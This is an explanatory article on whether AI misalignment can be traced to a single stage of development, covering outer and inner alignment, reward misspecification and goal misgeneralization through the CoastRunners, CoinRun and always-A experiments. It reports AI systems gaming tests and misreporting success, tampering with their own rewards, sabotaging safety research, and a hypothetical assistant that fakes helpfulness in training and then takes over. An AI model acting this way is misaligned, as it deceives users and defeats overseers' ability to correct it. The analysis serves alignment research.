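# Can an AI system's misalignment be traced to a single stage of its development?

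## What does it mean to blame a stage of development?

In AI safety, misalignment means that an AI system competently does or pursues something its developers did not intend. For example, a coding assistant is misaligned if it disables the test that exposed a bug and then reports success. If it simply cannot find the bug, that is an ordinary failure of competence.

In a hypothetical case, a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function that gives February 30 days. A test, which is a short piece of code that compares the function's result with the right answer, keeps failing. The assistant changes the test's expected answer from 28 to 30, so the test passes even though the function is still wrong. It then tells the programmer that it has fixed the bug.

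Editing a test can be legitimate. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that the agents changed at least one test file in 37% of 1,259 fixes. Of the fixes that changed tests, three-quarters added test cases and only three fixes removed any. The February case is misalignment because the developers wanted a working function but got only a passing test.

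The company now wants to know what went wrong. One engineer blames the public code the model learned from, another blames the scoring during training, and the sales team blames the customer's instructions. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask which stage of development is responsible, and to what extent, when a deployed model succeeds or fails. They want the answer for debugging and auditing. It can also matter commercially. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. When they do, blaming a stage can mean blaming another firm.

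### How developers build and deploy a language model

A large language model is a neural network that uses a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training changes the weights, and the stages differ mainly in what developers show the model and how they measure success.

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. Developers collect and filter a very large amount of text and code, then adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues documents. It can already act as a crude assistant if someone writes a request as a dialogue and lets the model continue it. *The persona selection model*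 (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early method that put fourteen sample conversations before the request. A base model has also learned what programmers commonly do in public code, and some programmers loosen a test when they cannot make it pass.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good answers. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how training after pretraining works, writes the quantity to maximise as

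$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is a request, *y* the answer supplied for it, and π(*y* | *x*) the probability that the model gives that answer. Training pushes those probabilities up. This is where a model learns the conventions of being an assistant. The developers of the Evon models, in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), list following a request, calling tools and keeping up a conversation among the things their base model still had to learn. The quantities can be large: *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, used about 9 million examples at this stage and describes the result as the floor on which reinforcement learning builds.

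Reinforcement learning drops the supplied answers. The model writes its own, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the reward. A simple reward for the coding assistant would be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In the notation of *Select and Improve*, the developers now maximise

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

which is the average reward *R* over answers that the model itself produces. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it departs from what its designers actually prefer, and a pass-or-fail score departs from it as soon as the assistant can write to the test files. The formula also shows why this stage cannot stand alone. An answer that the model never produces never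 earns a reward, so reinforcement learning starts from whatever the earlier stages made likely.

Deployment usually leaves the model's weights unchanged. Instead, developers connect the model to files, web access, filters and software that lets it carry out long tasks, and whoever runs it adds instructions. Together these make up the deployment context, which for the February bug included permission to write to the test folder and a standing instruction not to stop until every test passed.

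The boundaries between these periods are less firm than the names suggest. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that pretraining sometimes has a later part called "mid-training". The supervised stage of the Evon model consisted of several runs, one of which its developers discarded because of an error in splitting the data. Companies often continue fine-tuning after release in response to what users report, whereas Ngo and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that training ends before deployment begins. Zhang and colleagues define a stage as any chosen set of updates to the weights, and ask how the model would have behaved without those updates. This definition is precise, but it leaves out deployment with fixed weights, where there are no updates to remove. To blame deployment, one has to compare how the same weights behave under different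 instructions or permissions.

### Stages and factors

Pretraining is a period of development, while data is a kind of cause, here called a factor, that can act in several periods. "It was pretraining" and "it was the data" can both be true of the February bug, and neither follows from the other. In the invented history below, every period of the coding assistant's development has a possible weakness.

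| Stage | Data | What counts as doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public code in which some programmers loosen failing tests | Predicting the next fragment, whatever the quality of the code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations in which every bug has a findable fix | Matching the demonstration |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice tasks with editable tests, some of them too hard for the model | All tests pass |
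| Deployment | The customer's files and instructions | No training signal, unless the company later trains on feedback |

An engineer who says "bad data" could mean any entry in the middle column, and the repairs would have little in common. The right-hand column is ambiguous in the same way. Strictly speaking, only reinforcement learning has a reward, but Richard Ngo points out in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) that the same analysis may apply to other kinds of training if we replace the reward with the quantity they optimise.

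Inductive bias has no column because it is harder to locate. It is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well. If the assistant never encounters a test it can edit during training, "make the program correct" and "make the tests pass" fit its training data equally well, and which one it learns depends on inductive bias. The network's design and the method of adjusting the weights both contribute to this bias, as does everything the model retains from pretraining when it is fine-tuned.

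An experiment described in Anthropic's shorter *The persona selection model* illustrates that last contribution. When Anthropic trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the developers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the desire for world domination did not appear. Anthropic's explanation is that pretraining gives a model a stock of human-like characters, and that cheating is evidence of a malicious character only when nobody asked for it. The researchers leave open how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, an engineer who traces a fault in fine-tuning to "inductive bias" has partly traced it to pretraining, so blaming a factor and blaming a stage are not independent answers.

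Deployment context is also hard to classify as a source of misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misaligned behaviour as harmful output that arises for "intrinsic reasons", meaning reasons present in the system or its training, that the designers would not endorse. It treats the sources of misalignment as properties of the system, not of the setting in which it runs, but allows that some contexts may activate undesirable goals in a system whose goals are benign elsewhere. On this definition, the customer's instruction could set off the February edit without being the source of the misalignment. A company that asks only why the edit happened that afternoon would count the instruction as a cause like any other.

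### Four questions inside "what caused it?"

Part of the disagreement at the company comes from the word "cause", which can mean where a tendency originated, why it persisted, what triggered it on one occasion, or where someone can fix it.

A tendency's origin is the stage at which it first appeared. In the invented history, the base model already loosens tests now and then, before anyone has given it a reward, so the origin is pretraining. The company could check this by giving the base model the same repair task. If the base model had never loosened a test, and the habit had appeared only after a few thousand rounds of reinforcement learning, the origin would be reinforcement learning.

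A habit that arises early lasts only if later training doesn't remove it. Here the supervised stage failed to correct the habit because every demonstration ended in a successful fix, so the model never saw an assistant admit that it could not find the bug. Reinforcement learning then gave an edited test the same score as a repaired program. Investigators can easily overlook why a habit persisted, because searching the training data for bad examples won't reveal that good ones are missing.

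The trigger is whatever was different about this customer's session. The assistant repairs thousands of other programs honestly with the same weights, but this session combined a hard bug, write permission and an order to continue until all tests pass. Instructions can change such behaviour a good deal. For Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking*, part of an unofficial summary of the developer's report, gives a cheating rate on impossible coding problems of 37.5% with no special prompt and 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. If those second-hand figures are right, the prompt nearly halved the rate, but the model still cheated in one attempt in five, so the deployment context accounts for some of the behaviour and something in the weights for the rest.

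A problem that began at one stage of development may be fixed at another. The company could remove every loosened test from the pretraining data and start again, which would take weeks or months of computation. It could score practice tasks against a protected copy of the tests, which would mean repeating only the reinforcement learning. Or it could make the customer's test folder read-only, which it could do the same day. This last change would stop the assistant from editing the test but leave the underlying tendency in place. The assistant may instead write a function that returns 28 whenever the test calls it and is wrong otherwise.

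The engineer who blames public code and the one who blames the scoring need not disagree, because the first is explaining where the behavior originated and the second is explaining why it persisted. The sales team was describing what triggers it.

### The dispute over sorting

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone at the company agreed to ask only why the habit persisted, because researchers differ over whether its persistence can be traced to one cause.

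One side holds that failures can be sorted by cause, and that developers can use the cause to decide what to repair. Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* separates failures that come primarily from incorrect training rewards from those that come primarily from inductive biases, which roughly correspond to outer and inner misalignment. He suggests making this distinction more precise by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting the scores on a few hundred practice tasks stops the assistant from editing tests, the rewards were the main cause. If the assistant still edits tests in unfamiliar projects after the company corrects every score, a strong inductive bias is the better diagnosis, and the company should widen the range of training situations instead of checking the scores again.

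A wrong diagnosis can also do damage. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that chooses actions by predicting their results and then estimating how good those results are. If the system fails through incompetence, better predictions will probably fix it. But if its estimate of what is good is skewed, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. This is a solid argument for distinguishing incompetence from misalignment, but it gives less support to further sorting misalignment by its source, which needs a separate argument.

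The other side holds that the causes act jointly and that no fact remains about which one was responsible. Shah and colleagues distinguish incorrect training inputs from flawed "model cognition" that has other causes, such as inductive biases, but they warn that the two may not be clearly separable. Their own examples support this warning, since they list a possible reason of each type in four of their five scenarios. In one scenario, which resembles the February bug, developers reward a code-writing system according to how many of its proposed changes go into use, and it learns to write mediocre tests that are easy to pass. The possible reasons they give are a reward that ignores subtle defects and a learned goal of getting changes accepted. It is difficult to choose between these because the reward helped to produce the goal.

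Suppose that the edit in the invented case required the loosened tests in the pretraining data, the pass-or-fail reward and the write permission. This would be an interaction, in which the effect of each factor depends on the others. Removing any one of them would have prevented the edit, so each is a cause by the ordinary counterfactual test, but that test does not rank them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ngo calls his classification rough and concedes that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to every action, so he is not claiming that a failure has only one cause. His opponents can accept that every "what if" about the assistant's training has a definite answer. They differ over the word "primarily". Asking how much the rewards would have had to change does produce a ranking, but the ranking measures how easy a repair would have been. It is an open question whether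 it also bears on the failure's origin or persistence.

Another option is to settle the matter by agreement. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends that people define how they want to divide responsibilities between the reward function and the training process. The company would decide in advance whether its reward has to penalise test editing, or whether its training process has to produce an assistant that leaves tests alone without a specific penalty. It would then be clear which of the two was responsible for the February failure. However, another company with a different agreement could assign the blame differently for the same events.

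## How do the standard distinctions assign the cause?

Researchers have two standard distinctions for the cause of misalignment. One, published in 2019, separates outer from inner misalignment. The other, from 2022, separates reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization. Their definitions differ enough to change which failures count, though people often treat them as the same distinction.

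### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what people optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. For example, a designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't optimise for anything. In the paper's sense, an optimiser searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally.

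A training algorithm fits this description, since it searches through possible weights. The network it finds sometimes does too, as when the network predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, after the Greek word for "below".

The training algorithm and the finished network each have an objective. The base objective is the criterion the training algorithm uses to choose between possible networks, and in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion the finished network uses to choose between its possible outputs. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the training algorithm happened to find that performed well on the training tasks. The outer alignment problem is to close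 the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner gap with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an objective that gave 1 for reaching something red would always produce the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or to a red object, and its training record isn't enough to predict which. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent that goes for the red object pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective only on past data.

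After training, a mesa-optimizer chooses its actions by its own objective, and the base objective affects those actions only because it helped select the network. Inner misalignment therefore describes the objective the finished system acts on, without identifying which stage of training produced it.

The definition is also narrow, because only a mesa-optimizer can have this kind of inner misalignment. Whether a network is one depends on its internal workings, not its behaviour, so the February edit alone could not show whether the coding assistant was searching for a way to satisfy an objective or repeating a habit from public code. Later authors often drop the requirement that the system be a mesa-optimizer. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) traces outer misalignment to faulty rewards and inner misalignment typically to inductive biases,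 much as Ngo does. Hubinger and colleagues were comparing objectives, but this is a claim about causes and needs evidence from actual failures.

### CoastRunners and the faulty reward

The usual example of a faulty reward comes from OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, a 2016 post by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark about an agent trained on the computer game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The developers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

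The agent steered its boat in a loop around a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent also outscored human players by 20 percent, according to James B. Meigs of the Manhattan Institute.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling in CoastRunners to reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based scheme assigns a value to every position on the course and rewards the boat for the difference in value between its old position and its new one, so a full circle earns roughly nothing. The targets in CoastRunners kept giving reward as the boat circled. A perfect learner would have circled too, so the explanation doesn't depend on how the agent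 generalised, and more training would only have made it better at circling.

Even so, both the reward and the environment contributed to the failure. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, sorts most alignment failures into reward hacking, where a system exploits a flawed reward, and goal misgeneralization. It adds that the choice of training environment, or a bug in a simulator, can defeat the designers' aims just as a poor reward can. The lagoon illustrates this, since the same points would have done much less harm on a course where each target disappeared for good after one hit.

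### CoinRun and the correct reward

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do, and nothing for anything else. They trained it on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

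They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Since the coin had always been at the end during training, an agent that seeks coins would have earned the same rewards as one that runs right.

When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, so "run right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the agent's training method also used a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. The same reward and levels had produced two different mistakes in one agent. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic and the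 component that chooses moves have different inductive biases. But the two components also had different jobs, so the comparison does not completely isolate the bias.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from reward misspecification by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. Circling the lagoon scored very well, so the reward itself was at fault. Running past the coin earned no reward, so the agent was failing by the standard its developers had trained it on.

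### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

A low score is not enough, because an agent that gets stuck behind a crate also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore ask whether the system still looks goal-directed. They take the path τ (the sequence of situations and actions) that it follows in the new environment and compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

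Here *R* ranges over possible goals, written as reward functions, and *d* ranges over "devices", which are rules for reacting to each situation without any goal. The η terms are prior probabilities, or how likely each goal or rule was before anyone watched the system. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and the path is, on average, more probable under the agent formula than under the device formula.

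The researchers tried this on a small grid with paths they had constructed themselves. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was agent-like, compared with 0.07 for a random path. So the definition separates clear cases, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its subject in a way that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Inductive biases and chance, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which setting the developers get. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. "Capable"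 means that a little tuning, by a prompt or a small amount of extra training, would get the model to do the task well.

Shah's definition differs from Langosco's mainly in requiring that the agent be capable of the intended task. Suppose the coin is on a ledge higher than the agent has learned to reach, and the agent runs to the end of the level. Langosco's definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent scores nothing but is clearly pursuing some goal. Under Shah's definition it is a failure of capability, because the agent could not have fetched the coin.

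Neither definition requires the network to contain an internal search, and Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned mesa-optimizer as just one type of goal misgeneralization. They also match the two distinctions to each other. Outer misalignment is a difference between the designers' ideal objective and the one they actually used, and inner misalignment is a difference between the objective they used and the one the system's behaviour reveals. This makes "inner misalignment" a much wider category than it was in 2019.

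The term "goal misgeneralization" covers even a failure that happened without any change to the weights. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten worked arithmetic examples, each containing exactly two unknown quantities that the model had to ask the user for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which contains no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first". The training data here was the prompt, which belongs to deployment, so the term describes a way of going wrong but does not by itself identify a stage.

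Shah and colleagues' example of the language model InstructGPT shows how much a diagnosis can depend on facts about the reward. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it was trained mostly on innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" was a good rule, and then applied the rule too widely. Ngo and colleagues cite the case as a conjectured example of this. But the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. Langosco's test is easy to apply to CoinRun, where the reward is a line of code, but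 applying it to InstructGPT requires knowing how human raters would have scored an answer that they may never have seen.

### Repairing a generalisation failure with data

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 of the usual 100,000) greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In 2022 Shah and colleagues ran a slightly different version of the experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. Their agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

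Researchers attributed the failure to generalisation and fixed it by changing the data. Correcting the reward could not have fixed it, since the reward was already right in every level. But inductive bias may still have contributed. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on whether a model's inductive biases favour a proxy, a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one during training. A proxy may be easier to learn because it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

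*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead attributes goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data. CoinRun supports both explanations, because a learner biased toward coins over directions would have succeeded on the original levels, and the original learner succeeded when the levels were slightly different. The agent had plenty of levels, though, so its data was limited only in how much the coin's position varied.

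The amount of variety needed also differs from task to task. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

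An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its training data isn't completely ambiguous. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields protected the agents but earned no reward. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. They had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so their training contained the information to tell the two goals apart, but they had little need to use it. Agents trained in 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved as intended.

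### A language model that always answers A

A language model can make the CoinRun mistake by relying on the letters of the options in a multiple-choice test. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and trained ten language models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. They shuffled the options in one version of the training and always made option A the right answer in the other. The questions and answers were otherwise identical, and the reward was always factually correct. The models earned it for choosing the right option and using the required format, regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

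The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, got about 67% right after the shuffled training. After the always-A training, it got 26% right, about the same as guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right after the always-A training and chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models, however, kept high accuracy with the same reward and data. The confounded data made it possible to learn the shortcut of choosing A, but whether a model learned it depended on the model, and not simply on its size.

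Many of the wrong answers followed correct reasoning. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, and then chose A. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They measured it by having GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the reasoning behind a wrong choice supported the right answer.

| Model | After shuffled training | After always-A training | After further shuffled training |
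|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check, which only compares the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, gives a decoupling rate of 19% for Qwen2.5-3B after the always-A training, up from zero. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but it did rise. The rise also provides the evidence that Shah's definition of goal misgeneralization requires, since a model that reaches the right number and then picks A can still solve the problem. Decoupling did not rise for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, so its errors do not show that it kept this ability.

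The habit of answering A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic, management and similar topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average share of A answers rose from 27% to 77%. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of attempts when that was option A and in none when it was option B. An investigator who saw only the version with killing as option A might have concluded that the training had given the model violent values, when it had actually taught the model to pick option A.

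Mishra and colleagues then gave the affected models 200 more training steps with shuffled answers. This largely removed the decoupling in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects in two of its three training runs (see the table's last column). Success with varied data from the start therefore does not guarantee success with varied data added afterwards, or vice versa. The experiment used one deliberately extreme pattern, and its tests outside mathematics were small, so the figures do not indicate how often weaker patterns in real training data cause such habits.

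### One failure with two sources

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues name two possible sources of misalignment. One is specification gaming, which occurs when the reward or the training data gives the system incentives that its designers would not want. The other is goal misgeneralization, which they say can occur when the specification leaves several goals open. On this account, the first involves an incorrect specification and the second an incomplete one. Hubinger and colleagues had described the inner problem as entirely internal to the machine learning system, but Shah and colleagues attribute it at least partly to the specification that the developers supplied.

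Their example of a combined failure is a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues. Language models trained in settings where they could exploit small flaws, for instance by telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. The flattery was specification gaming, because the training rewarded it. The tampering occurred when the models generalised what they had learned to a new kind of situation. Explaining the tampering therefore requires both the faulty reward and the generalisation.

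Other authors put reward tampering in a single category, but they disagree about which one. *AI Alignment* treats it as a special case of reward hacking, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Even the paper on the always-A experiment has "reward hacking" in its title, although Mishra and colleagues define the failure as goal misgeneralization.

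Shah and colleagues also use the two sources to estimate the risk that worries them most, deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They think this would require specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and better planning. They describe specification gaming as very common and hard to avoid, and consider better planning very likely as AI improves. They are much less sure that misgeneralization will produce undesirable long-term goals, rating this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. The distinction is useful here, even though the predicted failure has several causes, because it shows which part of the forecast most needs evidence.

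### What each label recommends

Shah and colleagues propose a kind of repair for each label. If the training signal rewards the wrong thing, they recommend amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate outputs that people could not easily judge alone. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. If the signal is right but the system behaves badly in new situations, they recommend robust training, which covers a wider range of situations and searches especially for those that cause failures.

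Adding a thousand race courses would not stop the boat from circling if each had a lagoon full of returning targets. Conversely, in the always-A experiment, an inspector who checked all 1,266 training questions one at a time would find the right answer marked on every one, because the fault is visible only when the answers are viewed together.

A failure can also need both repairs, even if one cause is primary in Ngo's sense. Denison's models, for example, would need both better oversight of flattery and training on situations where tampering is possible. Rohin Shah has criticised sorting failures this way, although the repairs in his 2022 and 2025 papers still follow the distinction closely.

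The 2022 paper recommends checking the training signal first, since training in a wider range of situations helps little if the system is rewarded for the wrong behaviour in all of them. It also proposes keeping several models that fit the training data equally well and asking a person to decide whenever the models disagree. In CoinRun, a model that seeks the coin and one that runs right would disagree as soon as the coin was moved. But requiring unanimous agreement may lead to too many requests for help to be useful. Researchers could also change the inductive biases directly if they understood them well enough to predict which goal a system will learn.

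More varied data is the easiest of these repairs, but developers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule a woman's meetings with her friends, which were always in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking restaurants even though it knew she would prefer a video call. A few training examples of meetings held elsewhere could have prevented this, but the developers would have had to foresee that restaurants might close.

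## Why do researchers sort the same failure differently?

In January 2023 Rohin Shah, who had helped write the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization, published a quiz about an imaginary coding assistant. In training, programmers describe what they want, and the assistant writes a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. The programmers merge (accept) the request if it is useful, and they never misjudge whether it is. Every merge earns the assistant a reward. After deployment, the assistant builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

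The quiz also has a longer version of the story, in which the training and the programmers' judgements are the same but the assistant has noticed that it is in training. It writes useful pull requests to make the programmers believe it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each version was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. A majority called the short version outer, and almost everyone called the long version inner. These answers conflict, because the long version only adds detail to the short one. If that detail makes the case clearly inner, someone who hasn't heard it should allow that the case may be inner.

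The poll was informal, and Shah gives no exact counts. He also says that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is evidence only about quick judgements. One researcher defended the answers by arguing that the short version is ambiguous but much more likely to be outer, so people called it outer. Shah doubts that many reasoned this way, since he expects most researchers to find the long version a fairly likely explanation of the short one. He suspects that people respond to the story's emphasis, calling a failure outer if the story focuses on the training process and inner if it focuses on the model's reasoning. But most misalignment involves both a training process that produced a bad model and a model whose reasoning did the harm, so people who sort this way can put two descriptions of the same failure in different categories.

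### Sorting by objective

Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a more careful method. It defines outer misalignment as a gap between the designers' ideal objective and the objective they used, and inner misalignment as a gap between the objective they used and the system's behaviour.

Whether the farms' failure is inner or outer depends on which objective the developers used. If it was "how useful a programmer judges the pull request to be", the assistant does terribly, since nobody on the farm thinks the print statements are useful, and the failure is inner. If it was "how likely a programmer is to merge the pull request", the farms score very well and the failure is outer. The two objectives produced exactly the same rewards in training, because no captive merged anything there. Choosing between them requires knowing whether a merge by a captive would have counted. CoinRun avoids this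 problem because its reward is a line of code. But Shah complains that with human feedback, the category can stay unclear even to someone who knows everything that happened.

A commenter on the quiz thought this was the wrong complaint, because developers can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward function or asking the people who gave the ratings. The commenter objected instead that a reward the model never received had no causal influence on it, so it makes no sense to use that reward to classify what the model does. Shah agreed that this was another good reason for scepticism.

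Suppose two companies train assistants on the same data with the same random numbers and get identical weights. Their scoring programs differ only in the line that scores a forced merge. One company's program gives it full marks and the other's gives it zero. That line never ran, because no forced merge occurred in training. If both assistants now build farms, sorting by objective classifies the first company's failure as outer and the second's as inner, although the two models have identical histories. The label can't identify a cause if it changes while all the causes stay the same. The line would start to matter if the companies continued training after release, because it would then run as soon as someone merged a request under duress.

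### Sorting by the quality of the feedback

Shah's other method is based only on the training that took place. The failure is outer if the developers gave bad feedback on the training data, and inner if their feedback was good but the model generalised badly from it.

With this method, researchers no longer have to imagine rewards for situations that never came up, though they still have to imagine them for actions the assistant didn't take, such as leaving out a requested feature because it would have created a security hole. The method also fits the available repairs better. A company that sorts by objective might diagnose an outer failure, rewrite its score for forced merges, retrain on the same tasks, and get the same assistant.

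The classification depends on what counts as "good" feedback. On a lenient definition, good feedback rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones. The programmers in the quiz met that standard throughout, so both versions are cases of inner misalignment. On a stricter definition, good feedback rewards good outputs only if the system chose them for the right reasons. The programmers in the long version repeatedly failed to meet that standard, because they rewarded useful pull requests that the assistant had written to deceive them. The stricter definition therefore makes the long version a case of outer misalignment, though almost every researcher had called it inner. The short version is ambiguous because it doesn't mention the assistant's reasons.

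| How one sorts | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| By objective, if the objective was usefulness as programmers judge it | Inner | Inner |
| By objective, if the objective was getting merged | Outer | Outer |
| By feedback, if only outputs matter | Inner | Inner |
| By feedback, if reasons matter too | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Most common answer from the researchers | Outer | Inner |

No method in the table gives the answers that the researchers gave.

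Real feedback is also rarely all good or all bad. If the company in the February case had rewarded five edited tests among ten thousand practice tasks, its feedback would have been slightly bad, and the five rewards might or might not have made a difference. Shah asks how many pieces of bad feedback it takes before a failure counts as outer, and the method doesn't specify a number. Asking which fault mattered most may not help, because Shah thinks there is often no single root cause.

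Another commenter raised the case of a very capable system that causes a catastrophe during training, while the feedback is good and the situations haven't changed. In response, Shah drew the line at the moment the system starts to carry out its plan and called everything before it "training". This keeps the definition usable, but "training" then no longer refers to a stage of development. An investigator who reports that the feedback was good and the generalisation was bad may be describing two parts of a single training run.

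### Does the training data belong to the objective?

Researchers had already disagreed about these definitions in 2020, in the discussion of John Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). Wentworth asked what follows if training works perfectly. It then finds the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions, which is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

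where the *r* terms are the rewards at each step and the average is over the situations that occur in training. Now suppose that a trained system behaves badly after deployment. If its policy is the optimal one, then the training objective gave its highest score to a bad policy, so the objective was at fault and the failure is outer. If its policy isn't optimal, the training algorithm failed to find the best one. So if the objective is sound, an inner failure can happen only because the optimisation was imperfect.

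Wentworth's examples come from evolution, which he treats as a training process with reproduction as its objective. A taste for birth control pills didn't reduce our ancestors' reproduction, because there weren't any pills. Even perfect optimisation for their environment would not have removed that taste, so he calls it an outer failure. The objective was to reproduce well in the ancestral environment, which is different from reproducing well in the modern one. Masturbation was always available and presumably wasted a little effort, so perfect optimisation would have removed it, and he calls it an inner failure. One commenter objected that masturbation might have health benefits, but the argument doesn't depend on that example.

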